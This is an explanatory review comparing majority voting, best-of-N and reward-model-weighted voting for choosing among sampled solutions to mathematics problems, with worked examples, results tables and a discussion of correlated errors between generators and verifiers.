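# Verifier-weighted voting and correlated errors between generators and reward models

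## Choosing one answer from many sampled solutions

A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions to the same mathematics problem. One attempt may contain an arithmetic error that another avoids. Generating a hundred solutions instead of one therefore makes it more likely that at least one is correct. Researchers call this repeated sampling. The user still needs a rule for choosing a single answer from the samples.

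Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced a setup that much later work follows. A generator model writes 100 solutions to a problem, a verifier model estimates the probability that each is correct, and the system returns the solution with the highest estimate. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a simpler method, majority voting (also known as self-consistency), which needs no verifier and returns the most common final answer among the solutions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, combined the two methods into weighted voting, in which each solution's vote for its answer is weighted by the verifier's score.

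### Why mathematics

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. In GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems released by Cobbe and colleagues, every final answer is an integer, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could grade solutions by exact string matching in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In harder mathematics, the program also has to recognise different forms of the same number, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, an example from *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Otherwise it will split the votes for one answer between two. Voting doesn't work for essays, because two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence.

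When a problem has a known answer, the experimenter can also hide it while the rule picks a solution, then use it to check the pick. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose mathematics for this reason in *Inference Scaling Laws*. The check covers only the final answer, however, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out passes as correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) warn in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that automatic grading lets some such solutions through. In most of this literature, "correct" means only that a solution ends in the right answer.

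### Models that score solutions

A verifier is any model or program that judges whether a candidate solution is correct. A reward model is a verifier trained on labelled examples to give each solution a numerical score.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues attach that one label to every step of the solution, so the score after each step estimates the chance that a solution beginning this way will reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues use the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution. The labels are easy to produce because they require only a reference answer, and the labeled solutions usually come from the generator itself.

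A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution. Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions line by line and mark the first mistake. The resulting model scores every step, and a separate rule reduces these scores to one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the common choices: the product of the step scores, the smallest of them, or the last one. The choice of rule can greatly change the score of a single solution. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the product is about 0.26, the minimum is 0.4 and the last score is 0.8.

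The right way to combine step scores into a solution score depends on what the step scores represent. Lightman and colleagues estimate the probability that each step is correct, multiply these estimates, and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. In the process reward model of Uesato and colleagues, the label after each step covers all the steps so far, so the last score already applies to the whole solution. Multiplying also creates a slight bias against long solutions, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. Five steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.86, while twenty steps with the same score give 0.54.

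A generative verifier writes out its check in words before it gives a verdict. In the version of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, the model works through the candidate solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Since a written check can itself contain a mistake, the system samples K checks and averages:

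r = (1/K) · Σₖ P("Yes" | problem, solution, check k)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a man named Tim, who cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He pays 10 dollars for Netflix, while Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. One sampled solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16, and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars instead of 34. An ordinary reward model scored this solution at 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the pair and scored the solution at 0.0015. The example shows how smoothly a wrong solution can read. A generator could also easily repeat this mistake in other samples, which would give the wrong answer more votes.

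### The three rules side by side

Let solution i end in the answer aᵢ and receive the score rᵢ. Write 1[aᵢ = a] for a quantity that equals 1 if solution i ends in the answer a and 0 if it does not, and "argmax" for the choice that makes a quantity largest. The rules are then:

- Majority voting: return argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]
- Weighted voting: return argmaxₐ Σᵢ rᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a]
- Best-of-N: return aⱼ, where j = argmaxᵢ rᵢ

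The term "majority" is slightly misleading, because the winner only needs more votes than any other answer and may have well under half, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) makes explicit. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which a correct answer with 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. If all the wrong solutions agree on one answer, the correct one needs more than half. The result of a vote therefore depends on how the generator's mistakes are spread across answers as well as on how many there are.

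In weighted voting, an answer's total is its number of votes times its average score. When all the scores are equal, this is the same as majority voting. Otherwise, an answer with fewer votes can win only if its average score is higher by a larger factor than its vote count is lower. With a PRM, the weight can be either the minimum step score or the last step score; *SCAN* (2025) gives both versions. Best-of-N doesn't use vote counts, so it doesn't require checking whether two answers are the same, and a user can apply it to proofs or essays, which rarely match closely enough to be counted as votes for the same answer.

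The three rules can each choose a different answer from the same ten samples. Suppose six solutions give the answer 42 and score 0.3 each, three give 36 and score 0.7 each, and one gives 18 and scores 0.95.

| Answer | Number of solutions | Total score | Highest single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | **6** | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 36 | 3 | **2.1** | 0.7 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.95 | **0.95** |

Majority voting picks 42, weighted voting picks 36 (2.1 against 1.8) and best-of-N picks 18. Only the reference answer can show which of them is right. If it is 36, the samples had formed a wrong consensus, meaning that the most frequent answer was incorrect, and weighting by score corrected it. Best-of-N in that case relied on one very high score that was mistaken. If the reference answer is 42, majority voting was right and both rules that use scores rejected the correct answer.

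### Pass@N and the headroom above the vote

None of these rules can return an answer that the generator never produced, so the ceiling for any rule that selects among N samples is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the samples is correct. Cobbe and colleagues called it test@N. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) calls it coverage and treats it as the performance of a perfect verifier.

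An experimenter with a larger pool of samples can estimate the ceiling for smaller numbers without generating anything new. If c of n samples are correct, a random k of them include at least one correct solution with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example above, with 36 as the reference answer, n is 10 and c is 3. Two samples drawn at random then contain a correct one with probability 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

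Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses a system's probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the probability that the selection rule picks a correct candidate when one exists. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 90 have at least one correct sample and majority voting gets 60 right. The first factor is 0.9, the second is two thirds, and majority voting fails on 30 problems that have a correct sample. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between pass@N and a selection rule's success rate the generation-verification gap. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) calls this gap selection headroom when the rule is majority voting.

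In those 30 problems, at least one sample is correct, but a wrong answer gets more votes or ties. A verifier could correct these votes by giving the right answer more weight. The vote is also wrong on the 10 problems with no correct sample, where no weighting can help. Because a verifier can also overturn some of the 60 correct votes, 30 problems is the upper limit on its net gain, and this limit is little help in predicting how much a given reward model will gain. Drawing more samples never lowers the number of problems a verifier could get right, but it can turn a correct majority vote into a wrong one.

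### When the votes and the scores go wrong together

Two models make independent errors if one being wrong on a problem doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Suppose the vote is wrong on 20 problems out of 100 and the verifier misjudges the winning answer on 10. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 2 problems. If both fail on 8, their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply this comparison to pairs of language model judges. They record a 1 for each item on which a judge errs and a 0 otherwise, compute the correlation between the two judges' records, and compare the number of joint errors with the number expected under independence.

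The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of how correlated their errors are, because two accurate models agree most of the time by being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) look only at the questions both models get wrong and count how often their wrong answers match. A reward model outputs a score and has no answer to compare, so the test for it is whether it gives high scores to the wrong solutions that the generator tends to write.

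Verifiers are usually summarized by their false-accept rate, the share of incorrect solutions they judge correct. This average can hide whether the errors cluster on the same problems. For example, suppose each problem in a set has six incorrect solutions that share one wrong answer, and two verifiers both have a false-accept rate of 10%. The first errs independently on each solution, so the chance that it accepts all six solutions to a given problem is one in a million. The second accepts all six on one problem in ten and rejects all six on the rest. The second verifier has a blind spot, a kind of error that the generator makes and the verifier regularly fails to catch. According to Iyengar, real verifiers lean towards the second pattern, and a plausible wrong answer that gets past one tends to get past the others too.

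Suppose the six solutions ending in 42 in the ten-sample example score 0.8 instead of 0.3, while the other scores stay the same and 36 remains the reference answer. The weighted total for 42 rises to 4.8, against 2.1 for 36. The weighted vote now favours the wrong answer by about 2.3 to one, compared with two to one in the plain vote, so anyone who reads the margin as a sign of confidence will be more confident in a mistake. Best-of-N still returns 18, which is also wrong. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether, when a generator's most common answer is wrong, a real reward model scores that answer nearer to 0.3 or to 0.8.

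## The case for letting a reward model choose or weigh answers

Majority voting uses only the final answer of each solution, and researchers who favour reward models object that this throws away most of the evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K problem in which Mark buys three packs of trading cards for 1,800 dollars each and finds cards worth 4,000, 1,000 and 30 times 50 dollars. Majority voting returned a profit of 6,500 dollars, the value of the cards alone. The solution behind this answer calculated the 5,400-dollar cost in its first line but never subtracted it. The verifier scored this solution at 62.3%, and a solution that reached the correct profit of 1,100 dollars at 91.2%. If the other solutions with these answers scored about the same, weighted voting would pick 1,100 as long as 6,500 had less than 1.46 times as many votes.

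A correct answer, however sound its reasoning, also loses the vote whenever one wrong answer is more common. In an extreme example from Lightman and colleagues, the generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about two out of 1,860. Most attempts failed because it is hard to see which trigonometric identities will help. The PRM still ranked a correct solution first. That answer could have won a vote only if almost no two wrong solutions had agreed.

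We can expect this from a reward model because checking is often easier than solving. In the trigonometry problem, the solver has to choose a useful identity at each step, while the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the one before. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason to train verifiers, calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general".

Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that reward models do assess the steps of a solution. Their ORM's predictions agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. They argue that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer.

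### Grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on the GSM8K training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made the samples too similar. Accuracy on a single guess kept rising, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses fell. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from each generator and trained a verifier of the same size to predict which solutions reached the right answer.

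On the test problems, the 6-billion-parameter generator with its verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. The comparison favors the verifier because the small model had 100 attempts at each problem and the large one had only one. It also leaves out majority voting, so we can't tell how much of the gain would have come from counting answers alone. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

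When they varied the number of samples for the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Extra samples make it more likely that at least one solution is correct, but also that a wrong one gets a very high score, and best-of-N fails whenever a wrong solution scores highest. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of a thorough check. If so, verifying is easier than solving partly because the verifier doesn't fully check the solution, and a wrong solution that looks like a typical right one could pass.

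Cobbe and colleagues partly repaired the weakness of best-of-N by letting several top-ranked solutions vote. A vote among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 samples, and a vote among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. The scores therefore did most of the selection, excluding at least 95% of the solutions, but voting among the rest still worked better than choosing the highest-scoring solution.

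Weighted voting, by contrast, keeps every solution in the count. Li and colleagues tested it with 100 solutions per problem, 20 from each of five prompts with different worked examples. Their verifier was a version of DeBERTa, a much smaller model from a different family than the OpenAI generators, which they trained on solutions to 1,000 problems. They then compared the three rules on the same GSM8K samples:

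| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | **30.6%** |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | **68.9%** |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | **82.3%** |

Weighted voting performed best with all three generators. In the last row, the solution the verifier scored highest was right 14 points less often than the unweighted vote, yet using the same scores as weights improved the vote. Scores can be higher on average for correct solutions than for wrong ones even if the highest-scoring solution is often wrong. Weighted voting relies only on that average difference, because a mistaken score is just one term in a sum.

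The gain over the vote was small for this generator, at 2.3 points. Li and colleagues also report a gain of 5.6 points, but this compares their full method with a vote over samples from a single prompt. Using five prompts had already raised the vote's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%, so more than half of the 5.6 points came from more varied samples.

Their most dramatic result was on CLUTRR, a non-mathematical test in which the model infers how the characters in a short story are related. With code-davinci-002, majority voting answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and weighted voting 95.9%. The verifier therefore corrected nearly all the cases in which the generator's most common answer was wrong. It had learned from 1,000 labelled questions of the same kind, while the generator had seen only a handful of examples in its prompt. A verifier can overturn a wrong consensus this reliably when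 it has information about the task that the generator lacks.

Uesato and colleagues compared weighted voting, best-of-N and plain voting using a 70-billion-parameter model and 96 samples per problem. When the generator had been fine-tuned on worked solutions, weighted voting had an error rate about one percentage point lower than best-of-N. The gap was slightly larger when the generator had also gone through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own higher-rated solutions. Weighted voting had a much larger advantage over a plain vote, cutting the error rate from 41.4% to 27.8% for a generator that had only been prompted with examples, from 22.3% to 14.1% for the fine-tuned one, and from 17.8% to 12.7% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with an ORM. The gain in percentage points shrank as the generator improved, but weighting still removed roughly a third of the plain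 vote's errors each time.

Uesato and colleagues also had human raters look for reasoning mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer, which final-answer accuracy doesn't measure. Majority voting can't choose between solutions with the same answer, so they picked one at random from those that agreed with the winner, and 11.4% of these contained a mistake. When the PRM chose the solution, 3.5% did. The raters often disagreed, and the plausible ranges (4.8% to 18.0% and 0.5% to 6.5%) overlap slightly. The difference matters in teaching, for example, where a student needs a correct explanation as well as the answer.

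The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. On GSM8K, when the system declined the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Most of its wrong answers therefore had relatively low scores, whereas a reward model that shared all of the generator's mistakes would have scored them highly.

### Harder problems and step-by-step scores

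Lightman and colleagues moved the comparison to MATH, a set of competition problems, and used a much stronger generator. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They trained their PRM on about 800,000 step labels, from a dataset they had deliberately skewed towards convincing wrong solutions, and their ORM on 100 randomly drawn solutions per training problem.

With best-of-N selection, the ORM did slightly better than majority voting and the PRM did much better than both. The PRM solved 78.2% of the problems when it chose among all 1,860 solutions, and its lead widened as the number of samples grew. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, saw a decline beyond 400 samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy also fell slightly as it had more solutions to choose from, because some wrong solutions scored higher than the correct ones. The PRM's accuracy did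 not fall on the same samples.

The training sets of the two reward models differed in size and selection, so this experiment alone can't show that labelling steps caused the improvement. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled version in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label. The models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every training set size.

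They also tried weighting votes by the PRM's scores, and it "did not noticeably improve performance" over best-of-N. On GSM8K, by contrast, weighting beat best-of-N for both Li and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the quality of the scores. Counting votes protects against a wrong solution with a very high score, which helps little when the PRM rarely produces such scores. Weighted voting is therefore most useful when the verifier is good enough to add information but too unreliable to choose the answer alone.

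Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on exams released after the generator's training data had been collected. They used three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 10 and 12). Each method chose among 100 samples.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM, best-of-N | PRM, best-of-N |
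| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | **86.7%** |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | **80.0%** |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | **86.7%** |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | **53.2%** |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | **72.9%** |

The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM beat the vote overall but lost to it on all three AP exams, by about five questions in calculus and two each in chemistry and physics. Its overall lead came entirely from the AMC problems, where it got about 14 more questions right than the vote. The vote was wrong on two out of three of those problems, so a selector had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to overturn. On the AP exams the vote was right at least 70% of the time, and the ORM overturned more correct votes than wrong ones.

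The generator, the ORM and the PRM were all fine-tuned from the same base model, GPT-4. The PRM still found correct solutions that the generator rarely produced, but it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgements that the base model lacked. The experiment included no reward model from another family, so we can't tell how many of the PRM's remaining mistakes came from the shared base.

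Some of those mistakes look like ones a generator would make. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A sampled solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from, so ten outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the mistaken step. The generator solved this problem in only 18.5% of its attempts, so if many of the failed attempts contained the same mistake, both the vote and the PRM's scores would have favoured 1/6.

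### Generators that score their own solutions

Human labels for 800,000 steps are expensive, and later researchers looked for cheaper ways to get useful scores. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) reused data from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and a program marks each one right or wrong. They used the same marks to teach the model to verify its own solutions. The model scores a solution by the probability of "Yes", as in the generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues, but it doesn't write out a check first.

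Sareen and colleagues compared majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes short solutions, weighted voting beat the other two with eight or more samples per problem. The evidence is less clear for a model of the same size that writes long chains of reasoning. They say in one place that the trend also holds for this model, but elsewhere they name best-of-N as the most efficient rule for it.

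The verification training was essential. When a model without it judged its own solutions, best-of-N gave the worst results of the three rules, well behind majority and weighted voting. On a balanced set of right and wrong solutions, where guessing gives 50%, verifier accuracy rose from about 50% to about 80% as the weight on verification during training increased. A model can therefore learn to catch many of its own errors, but it may not be able to do so without this training.

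Training the model to verify better sometimes made it worse at solving problems. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, the heavier emphasis on verification cut the share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt from about 54% to 35%. With another, a moderate emphasis slightly improved the model's solving. On MATH problems with 512 samples, the jointly trained model scored 4% higher than one without verification training. Its better scoring of answers accounts for only part of that gain, because it also wrote better solutions.

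Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, tested a related idea on newer models. They left the generator unchanged and added a small module that reads the internal state the generator has already stored while writing a solution. From this, the module estimates the probability that the solution is correct. It learned from solutions by the same generator, labelled by final answer. In weighted voting, Zhuang and colleagues first dropped the half of the solutions with the lowest scores. All the results below use 128 samples per problem:

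| Generator and contest | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 73.4% | **83.3%** | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 53.9% | **69.3%** | 83.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 63.2% | **70.8%** | 83.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 41.8% | 47.1% | **49.6%** | 68.8% |

As on GSM8K, the scores worked better as weights than for picking a single answer. Best-of-N lost to the plain vote in three of the four rows, while weighted voting beat it in all four. Weighted voting also beat the plain vote with a third generator, Qwen3-8B, by 2.3 points on the 2024 contest and 5.4 points on the 2025 one. Dropping the low-scoring half of the solutions made little difference. For Qwen3-4B on the 2024 contest, weighted voting reached 82.1% with every solution included.

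These gains are large for a check that takes so little compute, but weighted voting still left many correct answers unchosen. Across the six combinations of generator and contest, it recovered between 9% and 49% of the gap between the unweighted vote and the pass@128 ceiling. Most of the off-the-shelf reward models that Zhuang and colleagues tested added little to the vote or did worse than it, so the result supports verifiers trained on the generator's own solutions more than it supports reward models in general.

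With only a few samples, a score can help by breaking ties. If two solutions disagree, the vote is tied, and any informative score is better than choosing at random. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), which concerns models small enough to run on a phone, the scores came from a single extra layer on top of the generator. On 500 MATH problems, weighted voting raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.7% with two samples per problem. With eight samples, where ties are rarer, the gain was only 0.7 points (from 77.5% to 78.2%), about the size of the variation between random draws.

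### Where the gains come from

If the case for using scores is right, the gains should come from problems where correct answers are a minority of the samples. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates these problems from the rest, using 32 samples per problem and excluding problems where all the samples were right or all were wrong. The verifier's advantage was concentrated on problems where correct samples were a minority. Where they were the majority, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing, and on GSM8K it did slightly worse than voting. A benchmark-wide average therefore understates how much a verifier can help on hard problems and can hide a small loss on easy ones.

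A reward model can improve on the majority vote only when the vote is wrong and at least one sample is right, which limits the total gain. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured this limit on 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests, with 16 samples from each of three open models. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%, so a perfect selector could have gained 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

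Larger samples contain more correct answers, but a verifier still has to find them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) covers 186 problems from the same five contest series, with 80 solutions to each. For Qwen3.6-35B, at least one solution was correct on 94.6% of the problems, and a verifier that scored solutions one at a time picked a correct one on 86.6%. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap between these two rates was 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. A good selector would still improve accuracy substantially on recent contests, even for models that solve nearly every problem at least once.

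One way to close this gap is to compare solutions instead of scoring each one separately. In *V1* (2026), a model rates two of its own solutions side by side. This method chose better solutions than separate scoring did with the same amount of compute. Seeing both solutions lets the model find where they diverge and focus on that step.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) divides the comparison of two solutions among five verifiers, which each examine a different aspect and then vote on which solution is better. In its worked example, a geometry problem from the AIME, only two of the eight candidate solutions were correct. One of the incorrect solutions wrongly squared a ratio of side lengths. Three of the five verifiers caught mistakes in it and voted for the correct solution, the one responsible for units abstained, and the one responsible for edge cases accepted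 the squared ratio. The correct solutions won all their matches against incorrect ones and met in the final. The wrong solution would have advanced if all five verifiers had accepted the squared ratio, so the method depends on the verifiers not all missing the same error.

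## The case for counting votes alone

A plain vote uses no verifier, so verifier errors can't affect it and nobody has to label solutions to train one. When Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting in 2022, they hypothesized that correct solutions agree on a final answer more often than wrong ones do. A problem often has several routes to its right answer, all ending at the same number, while mistakes can happen at any step and usually lead to different numbers.

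One example is a GSM8K problem about Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always took its most probable next token, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

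With 40 samples per problem, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and code-davinci-002's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, probably because it rarely found the right answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the generator gave that solution, adjusted for length. With these weights, PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because the probabilities barely differed between solutions. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator couldn't distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones, which would explain why others had trained separate verifiers.

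As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator produces it. A large enough vote therefore returns the generator's most likely answer, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out. Suppose a generator reaches the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time. One attempt is right 30% of the time, but a large enough vote is almost always right. If one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time instead, a large enough vote is almost always wrong.

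### One persuasive solution has one vote

In a vote among 100 solutions, a wrong solution counts only once, however convincing it is. Under best-of-N, a single wrong solution can decide the answer if the verifier scores it highest. Cobbe and colleagues blamed such solutions for the drop in their verifier's performance beyond 400 samples.

The problem persists with newer reward models. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, compared the vote with best-of-N using their own new PRM and eight earlier reward models, of which Skywork-o1-PRM was the strongest. These are the results with 64 candidate solutions per problem:

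| Benchmark | Majority voting | Best-of-N, Skywork-o1-PRM | Best-of-N, new PRM | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | **98.3%** | 94.2% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| MATH500 | **90.0%** | 81.3% | **90.0%** | 97.0% |
| Minerva Math | **52.4%** | 37.6% | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 85.8% | 55.8% | **88.0%** | 100.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 23.6% | 17.3% | **26.0%** | 55.0% |

The vote beat all eight earlier models on each of these benchmarks. The new PRM beat the vote on two, tied on one and lost on two. On OlympiadBench, one earlier model's score fell from 11.1% with two candidate solutions to 7.6% with 64, while the vote's rose from 12.2% to 23.6%. Some other earlier models did almost exactly as well with 64 candidates as with four, possibly because many solutions tied for the top score. If so, a better way of breaking ties might have helped them.

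Voting also takes little compute. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared it with a generative verifier at equal compute, on 128 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and verifier. They allowed each written check twice as many tokens as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks uses as much compute as 65 solutions without any. The compute for 256 plain votes is therefore enough for only about four solutions with 32 checks each. The verifier needed eight times as much compute as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

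This argument about compute has limits. The vote stopped improving at about 128 samples, so a user with compute left over after that gains nothing from more samples. On the hardest problems, 32 written checks per solution improved on the vote by up to a relative 30%. A reward model that outputs only a score also uses far less compute than 32 written checks.

### How good a reward model has to be

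Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, ran a broad comparison of the three rules. They used five generators with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek series, and seven PRMs. Each generator wrote 32 solutions per problem for the MATH training set and 112 per problem for MATH500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. The PRMs then scored these solutions. The table gives averages over the five generators, for the five PRMs with detailed results:

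| PRM | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: vote | MATH: weighted | MATH500: best-of-N | MATH500: vote | MATH500: weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 51.3% | 55.8% | **56.1%** | 48.3% | 53.3% | **54.1%** |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | **60.8%** | 55.8% | 59.6% | **59.1%** | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.2% | 55.8% | **58.2%** | 49.4% | 53.3% | **53.9%** |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.8% | 55.8% | **58.5%** | 50.1% | 53.3% | **54.2%** |
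| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | **64.0%** | 57.5% | 62.1% | 54.2% | 53.3% | **56.8%** |

The vote ignores the PRM, so its accuracy on MATH should be the same in every row. The 57.5% in the Skywork row suggests some of that row's solutions came from a different set. For the three generators whose vote figures match the other rows, best-of-N with Skywork still beat the vote by 3.1 to 10.4 points, so Skywork's lead on MATH looks real.

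Choosing the solution that Qwen-PRM800K scored highest was 4.5 points worse on MATH than counting votes alone. Doing the same with Skywork, the smallest of the five PRMs, was 6.5 points better. Being large or scoring every step therefore doesn't guarantee that a PRM will do better than the vote.

How accurate a reward model needs to be also depends on the generator. To replace the vote, it must pick a right answer more often than the generator's most common answer is right. On MATH500, Mistral-7B's vote was right 29.3% of the time, and best-of-N beat it with four of the five PRMs. Qwen2.5-7B's vote was right 66.0% of the time, and best-of-N beat it with only one of the same five. A reward model that improves on the vote for one generator may therefore do worse than the vote for a better generator.

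Best-of-N beat the average vote with four of the five PRMs on MATH but with only two on MATH500. The larger number of samples may have made a wrong solution more likely to get the top score. Another possible reason is that developers often train reward models on the MATH training problems, which would make the scores more accurate on those problems than on new ones. Kuang and colleagues changed the problems and the number of samples together, so it isn't possible to tell from their results how much each mattered.

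Weighting the votes was much safer than best-of-N. Weighted voting beat the plain vote on average with all five PRMs on both problem sets, though by only 0.3 points in the worst case. Kuang and colleagues also derive weights that work better than the raw scores. Both findings are evidence against ignoring the scores altogether. The results support the narrower claim that a user with a mediocre or untested reward model should keep counting votes.

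### Voting on the winners of best-of-N

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, found another way to combine scores with counting. The winner of best-of-N depends on chance, since a new set of samples can produce a different one. On one multiple-choice mathematics question, a single solution was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N was right less than 80% of the time however many samples it used. If the right answer is the most likely winner, running best-of-N many times and voting among the winners should find it more reliably than running it once.

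Generating new samples for each run would be expensive, so the method reuses one set:

1. Generate N solutions and score each one.
2. Draw m of them at random, where m is smaller than N. The same solution may come up more than once.
3. Record the answer of the highest-scored solution in the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and return the answer recorded most often.

The repetitions need no new text from the generator, and a formula can replace them. If we rank the solutions from the lowest score to the highest, the one in place k wins a draw with probability

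(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m.

Adding up these probabilities for each answer gives its chance of winning a draw, and the method returns the answer with the highest chance. In the earlier ten-sample example, six solutions gave 42 with a score of 0.3, three gave 36 with 0.7, and one gave 18 with 0.95. With m = 3, the answer 42 wins 21.6% of the draws, 36 wins 51.3% and 18 wins 27.1%, so the method returns 36. With m = 1, it is the same as majority voting and returns 42. With m = 10, it returns 18, because the top-scored solution appears in about 65% of the draws and wins whenever it appears, so m has to be well below N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to the square root of N or use a procedure to choose it from the samples.

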